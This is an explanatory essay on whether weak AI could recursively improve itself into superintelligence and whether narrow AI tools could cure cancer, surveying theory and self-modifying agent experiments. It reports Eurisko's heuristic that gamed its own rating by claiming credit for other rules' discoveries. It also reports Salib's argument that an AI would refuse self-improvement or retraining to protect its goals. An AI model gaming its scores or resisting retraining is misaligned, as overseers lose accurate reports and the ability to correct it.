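# Whether a weak AI could improve itself into superintelligence, and whether narrow AI tools could solve problems such as cancer

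## Two claims about weak AI systems

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system changes itself or builds its replacement, and each improved version is better at making the next improvement. The idea goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". The end point is usually taken to be superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual task. A separate question is how much good AI could do without reaching superintelligence, and in particular whether narrow tools that do specific jobs for human scientists could solve a problem like cancer.

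The self-improvement claim is that an AI well below human research ability could reach superintelligence by repeatedly modifying itself. The narrow-tools claim is that AI systems built for one kind of task may fail to solve hard scientific problems, however good they become at that task. Cancer is the usual example of such a problem.

Both claims matter to any plan to stop at weak or narrow AI. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, proposes such a plan in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He wants humanity to build neither superintelligence nor AI that matches people across the board and acts on its own, and to build more limited systems instead. This works only if the permitted systems stay weak and still deliver most of what people wanted from the stronger ones. If the self-improvement claim is true, they may not stay weak, and if the narrow-tools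 claim is true, they may leave cancer uncured even if they do. Aguirre thinks people would lose surprisingly little without the stronger systems, though he grants in the chapter *Engineering the future* that curing all diseases would take longer and that this is a real drawback.

Neither claim implies the other. Weak systems may be unable to improve themselves much and still be all that cancer research needs, in which case stopping early would sacrifice little. Or a weak system might be able to improve itself into superintelligence while narrow tools make no progress on cancer, which would be the worst case for Aguirre. However, doubts about narrow tools can motivate people to work on self-improvement. According to Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* (2026), the leading AI developers are racing to build self-improving models on the assumption that problems as hard as cancer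 require superintelligence.

### What "weak" means

An AI system can be strong at some tasks and weak at others, so "weak" needs an example. Suppose a system writes working code but cannot choose a good research question. If asked to speed up a training program, it will find the slow part, rewrite it and fix the bugs. But if asked what the laboratory should study next year, it will suggest something that other groups have already tried or that no affordable experiment could test. This system is well below human research ability, even if it codes faster and better than the people it works for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls uneven profiles of this kind "jagged", since a leading system may excel at a difficult task and fail at a simpler one.

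Developers describe some of their own systems in similar terms. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern". Huamani and Ortutay (2026) report in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* that it carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

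The self-improvement claim starts with a system that still needs a person to tell it what is worth doing. The more familiar story of an intelligence explosion starts with a much more capable one. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a version in which a company first develops a model that outperforms its top researchers at improving AI, then sets many copies of it to work. Starting with a weaker system makes the claim harder to defend, but also more alarming if it is right, because weaker systems are much easier to obtain.

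### What a system can change about itself

Self-modification covers any change an AI makes to its own code or weights, as well as building a successor. These differ enough to be worth discussing separately.

An AI product combines a trained model with ordinary software around it, called the scaffold. ChatGPT, for instance, is a product, and GPT-5 is one of the models that have powered it. The scaffold consists of the prompts that instruct the model, the tools it can call, the memory where it keeps notes, and the loop that keeps calling it until a job is finished. A system that can program can edit its own scaffold. It might add a step that tests code before handing it over. The edit requires very little effort and applies from the next run, but it doesn't change the model.

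A model's weights, the numbers inside its neural network, store what it has learned. Training sets them by running examples through the network and adjusting the numbers when the output is wrong. In most of today's products the weights then stay fixed, so using a model does not improve it. To change them, an AI can write or select new training examples and run the training program again. A more unusual method is to edit the numbers directly. Xataka's *Richard Socher, CEO de Recursive y experto automejora recursiva* (2026) describes an MIT experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rewrote weights in a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The edit stopped a reasoning loop that had kept the small model from using a mathematical skill it already had. This was not self-improvement, because Astra was editing a different model towards goals set by the researchers, but a system with access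 to its own weights could in principle try the same thing on itself.

Building a successor is a much bigger undertaking, because it involves choosing a design, gathering the data and training a new model from scratch. Pre-training, in which a model acquires its broad knowledge, takes weeks or months for a leading model and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. An AI can contribute to a successor without running the whole project. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Huamani and Ortutay that for years people have used one generation of models to write code for the next.

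Whether that already counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. Some AI companies use the phrase for any contribution an AI makes to better models, while others reserve it for a process that runs without people. Richard Socher, whose start-up Recursive works on the problem, uses a stricter definition. According to Xataka, he classes AI-assisted programming, or using an AI to train a smaller one, as automated research and only a very weak form of self-improvement. In his view, a fully self-improving system would have access to everything that shapes a model, from the training data to the last rounds of reward-based training, and could use it to build a new version of itself. People would still set the goals and rewards. A company's announcement that its AI is improving itself is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the AI changed a scaffold, a set of weights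 or a successor, and who decided that the change was worth making.

### Narrow systems, general models and agents

Bengio and colleagues define narrow AI as AI designed for one specific task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess, ranking search results or classifying species of animals. General-purpose AI can perform a variety of tasks. The border between the two is blurry, and *Narrow AI*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate has taken place, treats generality as a matter of degree. On this view, a large language model is far more general than a chess program because so much of life involves text, but it is not necessarily as general as a person.

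The unclear line between narrow and general AI causes problems in biology. AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind system, predicts the shapes of proteins and of other molecules bound to them. Bengio and colleagues list it as general-purpose because scientists can adapt models of its type to several related tasks, such as finding where a small molecule will attach to a protein. For the question of who or what could cure cancer, it seems more useful to call a system general only if it can take on most intellectual tasks, including choosing what to work on next. AlphaFold 3 is narrow by that test, because it only predicts structures and cannot decide which disease to study or detect that an experiment has gone wrong.

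A general model can also call narrow ones. Suppose a chemist asks a language model whether a compound might block a protein. The language model sends the protein's sequence to a structure predictor, passes the predicted shape to a program that estimates how tightly the compound would bind, and explains the result. The accuracy comes mostly from the narrow programs, while the language model chooses which program to use and interprets the output for the chemist's question. If this combination succeeds, it is not obvious whether to credit narrow AI or general AI, and people on both sides can cite it.

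An agent is an AI that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and calling tools. A developer can turn the same language model into an agent without changing its weights by running it in a loop, giving it the goal of finding a compound that blocks the protein, and letting it order laboratory tests and read the results. Agency is separate from generality. Aguirre treats autonomy, generality and intelligence as three distinct properties. In his examples, a bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but narrow, a small language model is general but neither autonomous nor especially capable, and AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, is highly capable at one thing.

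### Tool use and tool AI

The terms "tool use" and "tool AI" are often confused. Tool use means that an AI calls other programs or instruments, such as a calculator, a web browser or a laboratory robot. A tool AI answers or computes on request and leaves goals, plans and actions to people.

The second phrase comes from Holden Karnofsky, who in 2012 was co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) used Google Maps as his model of a tool. It scores many possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver is free to ignore. He described a tool and an agent as two-step programs that both start by calculating which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a fixed body of data D. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, while the agent carries out A.

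On this definition an AI that browses the web, writes files and sends emails in pursuit of a goal uses a great many tools and is not tool AI. A protein predictor that calls no other program is tool AI and uses no tools. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, gives a medical case: an AI trained on chemical structures sorts new ones into likely drugs and unlikely ones, and doctors run the trials and decide what to give to patients. (Gwern's own view is that arrangements of this kind tend not to last, because agents outcompete them.)

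Tool AI does not have to be narrow, either. Karnofsky thought that even an AI with fully general abilities could run as a tool, and that engineers could use it in a self-improvement process that would stop after a set number of rounds and produce a new tool. If he was right, keeping an AI from acting in the world does not by itself keep it weak. Aguirre's "Tool AI" includes systems with some autonomy, provided that people stay closely involved in what the system does and that there are guaranteed limits on what it can do unaided. "Tool AI could cure cancer" can therefore be a modest claim about software like Google Maps or a bold one about a general AI scientist that only gives advice, depending on the speaker's definition. The narrow-tools claim concerns only narrow systems, so an argument about a general AI in an advisory role does not refute it.

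### How anyone can tell that a change was an improvement

A system has to make attempts and find out which ones worked, whether it is revising its own code or looking for a drug. A verifier is whatever shows whether an attempt worked, such as a test suite, the final score of a game or a laboratory assay. Socher describes self-improvement as endlessly repeating the cycle of having an idea, implementing it and validating it. Xataka reports that he prioritizes making validation as fast as possible.

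Proof checkers are among the fastest verifiers. These programs read a mathematical proof written in a formal language and accept it only if every step follows from the rules. They can check a short proof in seconds, and few results are more trustworthy. They cannot check whether the theorem was worth proving or whether the formal statement captures what its author meant.

A training run is slower. To test a new learning method, researchers train one model with it and one without it, then compare the two on a set of test questions. This might take days with models of modest size. The result is also less certain, since a small gain can be luck, and a method that helps a small model may not help a large one.

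Clinical trials take years. Doctors give a new cancer drug to some patients and the standard treatment to others, then follow both groups. A trial that measures how many patients stay free of the disease for five years takes at least that long to produce a final result, and it can begin only after laboratory and animal studies.

When each attempt has to build on the result of the one before, the verifier's speed limits how many attempts a system can make. With a verifier that takes ten seconds, it can make 8,640 attempts in a day. With one that takes three days, it can make about 120 in a year, and with one that takes five years, two in a decade. More computers or more patients allow more attempts at the same time, which helps a good deal when the attempts are independent guesses, but doesn't shorten the wait for results. The verifier is then the bottleneck, the slowest necessary step, and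 it limits the whole process however fast the other steps become. In Gwern's example, a human overseer accounts for half of the delay in each decision a trading program makes, so improving the program can at most double the overall speed.

Both claims depend partly on how long it takes to test an idea. A weak system that rewrites its scaffold can check its work against a test suite within minutes, whereas one that designs successors has to wait for training runs. If slow experiments make someone doubt that AI will cure cancer soon, they also have some reason to doubt rapid self-improvement, to the extent that AI research depends on slow experiments too. How much it does has to be learned by studying AI research rather than cancer biology.

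There are three main positions on whether AI can cure cancer. The first is that only general AI, and perhaps only superintelligence, can cure it, because the disease is too complicated for human scientists even with excellent narrow tools. The second is that narrow tools will suffice if they have better data. Emilia Javorsky, a physician-scientist who wrote the essay *AI vs Cancer* (2026), lends support to this view by arguing on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that poor data, misaligned incentives and the complexity of biology hold back cures more than a lack of intelligence does. The third, which Transformer defends, is that neither kind of AI will bring a quick cure, because experiments and trials limit the speed of progress. This position is compatible with either of the others, since narrow tools might be all that scientists need and still take decades, and a superintelligence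 would also have to wait to find out whether patients survived.

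## Why a weak system might climb, and where it would have to start

### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

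By definition, a machine that beats everyone at every intellectual activity also beats engineers at engineering. Showing that it can design something better than itself takes another step, which the philosopher Chalmers (2010) supplies in *The Singularity*. People designed the first such machine, so a better designer than people should be able to design a better machine. That machine would be a better designer still, so the same reasoning applies again, provided that each machine does what it is capable of doing.

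Good's argument starts with an ultraintelligent machine, which is already a superintelligence. It gives a reason to expect that such a machine would lead to better ones, but no reason to think that a system well below human research ability could become superintelligent. Good did think it fairly probable that anyone who could build a machine of ordinary human ability could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. But that is a guess about what human engineers could do with more money, and he was too optimistic about timing, since he thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century.

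### Versions that start lower

Good had also sketched versions with less demanding starting points. In the earliest, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) specified no level of ability and said only that the explosion would start once someone had designed a machine "good enough" to design a better one. Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) proposed starting from the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He reasoned that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, and only about a million of those years produced anything specifically human, so most of the difficulty lies in reaching the lizard. With many times the money, engineers could probably get from the lizard to a baby, and with slightly more, to a baby Newton. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design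 a larger and more economical one.

The lizard improves nothing in this story. Human engineers do all the work until the machine reaches the level of a newborn Newton, and it starts designing only after it has been educated.

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, estimated that about sixty programmers working at his pace would need fifty years to write an adult mind. As a shortcut, he proposed programming a child's mind and sending it to school. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, puts the effort of raising such a child at less than 1% of the effort of programming the adult. Turing's weak machine would become strong by learning from its teachers. This isn't recursive self-improvement unless the machine also gets better at improving itself.

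Seed AI comes closer to the self-improvement claim. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its risks, developed the idea in the early 2000s. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes a seed AI as one whose changes enlarge its capacity to improve, rather than just its performance on some task. An AI that rewrites its chess module to play better chess is no better at making the next rewrite, but one that improves the module that finds faults in its own code is. A seed AI could be worse than people at almost everything, including conversation and physics, so long as it was good enough at understanding and redesigning itself. The whole proposal depends on how much of that ability it would need.

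### The starting threshold

Chalmers states the argument most carefully. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for superintelligence. He argues that there will be AI, and that AI will lead to AI+ because most methods of building AI can be improved. He then argues, much as Good did, that AI+ will lead to AI++. Each step assumes that nothing, such as a disaster or a deliberate ban, prevents it.

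The last step rests on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If it holds, and each generation is 10% more capable than the one before, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold gain. Chalmers sees several ways for it to fail. There may be an upper limit to intelligence, or more intelligent systems may not be better designers. Or returns may diminish, so that a gain of 10% leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, in which case the whole series levels off about 21% above where it began. (Whether real gains compound or fade is a matter for measurement.)

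Chalmers notes that the path to superintelligence need not start at the human level. It could start with a system far below that level, if that system could produce a significantly more intelligent one, which could then do the same. But he adds that humanity is the clearest case of a system with this capacity, and that it isn't obvious whether any less intelligent system has it.

In his formal version, G measures how good a system is at designing AI, and G′ is the highest G among the systems it can create. For a weak system to climb, G′ must be greater than G at the start, so that the system can build something better than itself, and G′ must then rise at least in proportion to G. The second condition is the proportionality thesis, and it can hold where the first fails. Suppose a system that scores 10 on G can create nothing better than an 8, one that scores 50 can just match itself, and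 one that scores 60 can create a 66. G′ rises more than proportionately with G across this range, yet the first system's descendants get steadily worse and only the third system's get better.

The starting threshold is the lowest ability at which a system's changes to itself make it better at improving itself. In this example, it is just above 50. A system below the threshold can't reach it alone, so people have to improve the system until it does. A proof that superintelligence would follow above the threshold doesn't show how much they must improve it first.

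Estimates of where the threshold lies differ enormously. Hall asks whether there is a level at which a learning machine can improve itself without limit, and points out that chimpanzees could never build an AI as clever as themselves, however long they had. Individual people don't show runaway self-improvement either. Hall suggests that the average person may fall just short of the required level, since research science seems to need an unusually high IQ, but that the scientific community as a whole reaches it. The IQ figures are weak evidence for a claim about unlimited improvement, but the point about the community is stronger. No lone researcher is known to have built a modern AI from nothing, whereas thousands of people with laboratories, computers and a shared literature have managed to improve AI. A language model differs from the chimpanzees because it has absorbed much of that literature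 in training.

The threshold also depends on the tests available to the system. A designer who can't predict which changes will help can still try ten thousand and keep the few that pass a test. This takes much less insight than designing a good change on purpose, but the test must be fast, inexpensive to run and hard to game, and it must measure the right thing. If it rewards better chess, the system will get better at chess but may not get better at improving itself.

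### Von Neumann's threshold and the introspection conjecture

The mathematician John von Neumann raised a version of this problem in the late 1940s. Machines usually make things simpler than themselves, whereas living things reproduce without losing complexity and, over many generations, produce more complex descendants. Von Neumann concluded that automata, his word for self-operating machines, have a critical size. Below it, "complication is degenerative", meaning that each automaton builds something less complex than itself. Above it, automata can build others as complex or more so, and the process may become explosive. By complication he meant roughly the ability to do difficult things, but he never defined it precisely.

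Von Neumann did show how a machine could avoid the decline. His imagined machine floats among a large supply of spare parts. It has a constructor, which builds whatever a blueprint describes, a copier, which duplicates blueprints without interpreting them, and a controller. It also carries a tape with the blueprint of all three. The controller has the copier make two copies of the tape, has the constructor build a new machine from one of them, and attaches the other to the new machine. The offspring is complete and can repeat the process. The machine could also include a fourth part with some other function. A random error in the blueprint for the first three parts usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce, but an error in the blueprint for the fourth passes to later generations and is occasionally useful.

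This is a threshold for passing on complexity, which is less than self-improvement. The machine has no way to determine whether an error was useful. That depends on the surroundings, where some offspring multiply faster than others.

In July 2026 Zhang and colleagues proposed a counterpart for AI, the introspection threshold. They define introspection as a system's ability to simulate its own operation closely enough to find faults and choose changes. They conjecture that below some level of this ability, self-improvement degrades and plateaus as errors accumulate, and that only systems above that level can sustain recursive self-improvement without people.

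What they prove is narrower. They start from Kleene's second recursion theorem, a standard result which implies that a program can be written so as to obtain and use its own source code. From this they construct a program that simulates itself for a limited number of steps, scores the result, modifies its code and hands over to the modified version. They then prove three things about such programs:

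- Starting from any one of them, a finite series of self-modifications can reach every possible program, and no part of the original is immune to change.
- A finite system that can deliberately rewrite any part of itself, with nobody supplying its code from outside, must contain a description of itself and machinery to read it.
- No general procedure can decide, for every possible modification, whether it is an improvement.

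The first result offers little encouragement, because its proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier that works through all possible strings of symbols in order. If a superintelligent program exists, it is somewhere in that list among a vast number of meaningless strings, and the theorem provides no way to recognise it. The second result has limited relevance to practical systems, because a coding agent can open the files that contain its scaffold. Zhang and colleagues would answer that such a system depends on outside help and isn't fully autonomous. That is fair, but a system that depends on a file server could still become dangerous.

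The theorems also don't specify any particular level of intelligence. A program that prints its own source code can be a single line long. The conjecture concerns something more demanding, an accurate working model of how one's own changes will turn out. Zhang and colleagues believe today's language models lack this, but they present that view as an assessment of the evidence, not as a consequence of the mathematics. They note that current models have no established access to their own weights during use, and that the weights are far too large to fit into the text a model can read at once.

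### The Gödel machine

If no general procedure can recognise improvements, a cautious system might make only changes it can prove are improvements. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed such a system in 2003 and called it the Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel.

1. The machine starts with a program that works on its ordinary task and a second program, the proof searcher, that runs alongside it. It also stores a set of axioms describing its hardware, its initial code, its environment, the rewards and costs of what it does, and the quantity it should maximise, which is its expected total reward over the rest of its life.
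2. The proof searcher generates possible proofs about possible rewrites, giving priority to short ones.
3. It looks for a proof that carrying out a particular rewrite now would bring more expected reward than leaving the code alone and continuing to search. Continuing to search includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later.
4. A checker verifies each proof. When one is valid and its deadline hasn't passed, the machine carries out the rewrite. This can replace almost anything, including the proof searcher.
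5. The new version carries on from there.

The comparison in step 3 gives the design a strong guarantee. Schmidhuber proved that any rewrite the machine carries out is globally optimal, meaning that waiting for an alternative would have been worse by the machine's own measure. The guarantee assumes that the axioms are consistent and that someone can write the utility measure down formally. Zhang and colleagues prove that if their self-modifying program accepts only changes with a proof of this kind, it becomes equivalent to a Gödel machine and has the same guarantee.

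In theory, a Gödel machine can start very weak. Chalmers cites it as a theoretical example of self-improvement below the human level, but adds that nobody had implemented one and that the practical obstacles were large. The theorem guarantees only that any rewrite the machine makes is an improvement, so a machine that never finds a proof, and therefore never changes, still satisfies it.

A system that must prove a change is an improvement before making it could replace a slow sorting routine with a faster one, because it could prove that both give the same output and that the new one takes fewer steps. It couldn't prove that a new method of training neural networks would help. That depends on the training data, how the trained network behaves and the problems people will bring to it next year, and nobody has axioms from which to derive those things. A more powerful theorem prover would shorten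 the search for a proof but wouldn't supply the axioms. The requirement for proof therefore excludes most of the changes that have made AI more capable, because researchers found those by trying them.

Even with good axioms, a machine that requires proof before rewriting itself faces two limits. It will miss some improvements, because no procedure can recognise them all. It will also find it hard to certify a successor that reasons as powerfully as it does, because a consistent formal system of this kind can't prove its own soundness. These limits don't rule out all useful rewrites, but they help explain why builders of self-improving language-model agents have dropped the proof requirement and test each change on sample problems instead.

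### Evolution

Evolution produced human intelligence without proofs, a designer or foresight, which makes it the best evidence that a climb can start from almost nothing. Chalmers uses it to argue that AI is possible, because if a blind process produced human intelligence, people who can think ahead should be able to produce it much faster.

Hall draws the bolder conclusion that some technique keeps evolution's search manageable as complexity increases, and that programmers could copy it if they understood it. A process that searches for useful structures and builds on what it finds faces ever more possible combinations as the structures grow. On that reasoning, evolution should have stalled at single-celled life, but it went on to produce more complex organisms.

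But evolution differs from a weak AI working on itself in several ways. It acted on whole populations, so no single organism had to redesign itself. Selection depended on whether organisms actually survived and reproduced, so there was no separate score to manipulate. Each test took a lifetime, and although an immense number ran at once, the whole process took billions of years. Turing called the survival of the fittest "a slow method for measuring advantages" and expected an experimenter with some intelligence to do better. Luck may also have played a part. Anyone who asks how intelligence evolved must live on a planet where it did, so its evolution here is weak evidence of how often such a search succeeds.

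Evolution therefore shows that the starting threshold can be extremely low for a search with a vast number of trials and a reliable test of success, but not that a weak system could improve itself with few trials or with a test it made itself.

### Eurisko

Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, was the best-known early attempt to build a program that improved its own methods of improvement. Its predecessor, AM, explored mathematics, starting with about a hundred basic concepts, mostly from set theory, and some 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to try next. AM rediscovered the counting numbers, multiplication and primes, but then made few new discoveries. The heuristics that had worked well in set theory gave it little guidance in number theory, and it could not invent new ones.

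Lenat built Eurisko to remove that limit. He stored heuristics in the same form as any other concept, so heuristics could work on heuristics, including themselves. Eurisko's most famous success came in Traveller, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships. Eurisko tested designs in simulated battles and adjusted its rules based on the results. In 1981, Lenat won the national tournament with the fleet it produced. He gave the program about 40% of the credit and himself the rest, because he had regularly reviewed its results and steered it.

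It stalled as well. Lenat and John Seely Brown offered an explanation in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984). AM wrote its concepts as short programs in the language Lisp, which suits mathematics so well that a small change to a short definition often produces another meaningful mathematical idea. A nearly blind search therefore kept finding things. Heuristics written in Lisp were long and intricate, and small changes to them mostly produced nonsense. To get Eurisko going, Lenat had to give it a language in which small changes to heuristics made sense too. Much of the power therefore came from a representation that a person had chosen. Lenat later put more weight on a second cause, the program's lack of ordinary knowledge, and spent decades on Cyc, a project to write such knowledge down by hand.

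Eurisko also had trouble measuring its own progress. One of the heuristics it invented soon earned almost the highest possible rating without improving anything. Lenat found that whenever another rule made a valuable discovery, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers.

So a program can read and rewrite the rules by which it improves, as seed AI requires, and still get stuck at a low level. Hall reports that decades of such failures led many AI researchers to call the idea of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy". Eurisko is weaker evidence against today's systems than it was against those of the 1980s, because both of Lenat's explanations for its stall have lost some of their force. A language model has much of the everyday knowledge he found missing, and the edits it suggests to a program usually make sense. But a self-improving system could still fail the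 way Eurisko did when one of its heuristics got credit for other rules' work.

### Objections

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that intelligence depends not only on a brain but also on a body, an environment and above all a culture. A clever person raised without language, books or tools would achieve very little, and no individual human brain has designed an intelligence greater than its own. So improving a brain or an AI should soon stop helping if everything around it stays the same.

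One reply is that environment isn't enough either. Chimpanzees raised in human homes did not develop human-level intelligence, so something about the brain makes a very large difference. Hall replies that machines with human-level ability could also take the place of the culture, because engineers who can build one can build enough of them to emulate a scientific community. Some systems also generate part of their own environment, as AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. These replies work better for human-level systems than for weak ones. A thousand copies of a system that can't choose a good research question don't obviously amount to a scientific community, and AlphaZero could use the exact rules of the game to determine who had won.

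The writer Ted Chiang, in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021), pointed to programs that already improve themselves. A compiler translates code written by people into instructions a computer can run. Suppose a programmer writes a new compiler that produces very fast programs, but has only a crude old compiler to translate it with. The new compiler will produce fast programs but run slowly itself. If it then translates its own source code, the resulting version does the same job faster. If that version translates the source code again, it produces an identical copy, so further improvement requires a person to write a better compiler.

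This shows that running faster isn't the same as designing better, though people sometimes confuse the two. But compilers stop improving themselves after one round for a reason that needn't apply to AI. A compiler has to preserve the behaviour of whatever it translates, so it can't add new ideas to its own source code. An AI that edits source code is doing the job of Chiang's programmer. We can test whether it can make more than one good improvement by letting the improved version try again.

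Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, objects on practical grounds. In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* (2026), he says a system can't recursively improve itself unless it can also enhance its training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. He adds that programs have refined themselves in response to feedback for decades, but that doing the research needed for a more powerful successor is much harder.

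AI systems have begun to work on training, one of Bentley's three requirements. In an experiment that Live Science describes, a system called A-Evolve-Training tried out training methods on a language model with 30 billion parameters and used the results to decide what to try next. Over four rounds, it raised the model's scores modestly. New hardware helps but isn't necessary for every improvement, since better software gets more out of the same chips. Hardware could still limit how far a system improves, and one that had to build a chip factory would be slow and conspicuous. The testing requirement is harder to meet, because no quick test can establish that a successor is more capable in general rather than better at exploiting the tests. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, expects people to hand over responsibility gradually, with no obvious last human-built model. In that case,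 Bentley's requirements would limit the speed of the handover, and people would keep meeting some of them for a long time.

Even a system that could build a stronger successor might not want to. People worry that a more capable AI could have goals that conflict with theirs and could overpower them. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI has the same reason to worry about a more capable successor.

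An AI that copies its own reward system into its successor could still produce a successor with different goals, because training can instil a goal that only resembles the one its designers rewarded. Salib describes an AI whose trainers rewarded it for opening chests with keys. In training, keys were always scarce. When researchers put it in a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half of them were useless.

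Salib then asks in what order an AI would gain three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk in doing so, and aligning a successor, which means making sure it keeps the right goals. Recognising the risk looks easiest and alignment hardest. If AI systems gain the abilities in that order, they will understand the danger before they can act on it, and will prefer not to improve themselves until they have solved alignment. Salib predicts a plateau at roughly human ability, at least if the decision is left to the AI systems.

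Good had anticipated a simpler form of this objection. He wrote in 1962 that a selfish machine might refuse to design its replacement, but that people could let it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. Salib answers that a retrained system can also end up with different goals, so the original has reason to refuse retraining too. This applies most clearly to changes in the weights. An AI that adds a testing step to its scaffold has much less reason to fear for its goals. Chalmers thinks a lack of motivation is what is most likely to prevent an intelligence explosion. He adds that a single system that greatly values creating a more capable one may be enough to start an explosion, if it arrives first.

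The objection has less force for a weak system, because people can decide to improve it whatever it would prefer. A developer can run the training, choose the successor and switch off the old version. Salib excludes narrow systems with no awareness of their own goals from the argument, and warns that people might use such systems to improve AI.

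## Agents that rewrite their own code

Since 2023, researchers have built systems in which a language model edits the program that runs it, called its scaffold. In most of them, the agent reads its scaffold and writes a change to it, and the researchers' software runs the changed version on a set of tasks, usually programming problems with automatic tests. If the score rises, the change stays, and the new version makes the next change. The model's weights usually stay frozen, so only the scaffold changes.

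The automatic test is the main advance on Eurisko, which depended on its user to prune unproductive heuristics, as Ren, Chen and colleagues point out in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). But unlike the proof the original Gödel machine required, a passed test doesn't guarantee that a change is an improvement.

Programming suits this loop because the scaffold is a program. An agent that gets better at fixing other people's code should also get better at fixing its own, which would make the improvement recursive.

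### One loop, three language models

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues ran an early version of the loop in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023). They wrote a short program, the seed improver, that takes a piece of code and a way of scoring it, uses a language model to generate several candidate improvements, and returns the highest-scoring one. Then they gave the seed improver its own source code to improve.

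To do this they needed a score for improvers. They had each improver work on programs for a test problem and took the average score of the programs it returned:

û(I) = average over tasks of u(I(u, s, L))

Here I is the improver, L the language model, s the starting program for a task, and u the function that scores programs for that task. Running the previous improver on itself produces the improver of round t: I(t) = I(t−1)(û, I(t−1), L).

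The test problem used strings of ten bits. Each string's correct label depended on whether a hidden subset of its bits contained an odd number of ones, but some of the given labels were wrong. The program had to work out the correct labels for new strings.

With GPT-4, the average score on fresh puzzles rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement. Zelikman and colleagues then tested one of the better improvers on five new problems, and it beat the seed improver on all five. The score rose from 21% to 75% on finding values that satisfy a logical formula, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on assigning facilities to locations.

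With the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the average score fell. Only three of 25 GPT-3.5 runs produced a gain of 3% or more. GPT-3.5's ideas were often sensible, but its code was too simple or wrong. For example, some of its improvers replaced random strings in the code they were working on. Short puzzle programs often still worked after such changes, but the improver itself was longer and tended to break. Other improvers returned their input unchanged, which stopped any further improvement.

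GPT-3.5 started ahead, with 65% against GPT-4's 61%, mainly because GPT-4 wrote more ambitious programs that ran out of time. The starting score therefore did not predict which model's score would rise. This is consistent with a starting threshold, since GPT-4 tended to improve on what it had and the weaker models tended to make it worse. The experiment was small, the models are now obsolete, and the threshold applies to one loop and one kind of puzzle. Zelikman and colleagues did not think the resulting scaffolds were better than those experts wrote by hand, and they suggested that a larger budget or a stronger starting scaffold might compensate for a weaker model.

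### The Darwin Gödel Machine

STOP improved a small program that calls a language model. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) applied the loop to a full coding agent, SICA, which can edit its entire codebase, including its prompts. SICA itself, rather than a separate program, looks for changes that make it cheaper, faster or better at its benchmarks.

A system that always builds on its best or latest version can get stuck, because a useful change may lower its score until another change is made that complements it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept an archive of old versions to avoid this. They started with one simple agent, built around Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had a command line and an editor that could only show or overwrite whole files.

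In each round, the software picks a parent from the archive. A second language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent writes that improvement into a copy of its own code. The new agent then attempts ten tasks, and if it can still edit code, it attempts another 50. The best candidates on SWE-bench, one of the two benchmarks, attempt 140 more. Any agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

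The choice of parent favours agents that score well and have few working offspring. An agent with score α and n working offspring gets the weight

w = 1/(1 + exp(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

and its chance of selection is its share of the total weight. An untried agent that solves half the tasks has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of an untried agent that solves a fifth. After nine working offspring, the better agent's weight falls to 0.05, and the two are almost equally likely to be chosen. No agent's chance ever reaches zero unless its score is perfect.

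Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot. SWE-bench consists of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot consists of programming exercises in several languages. The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on their subset of SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on all of Polyglot. An openly available, human-written agent that used the same language model scored 51% on the same SWE-bench tasks.

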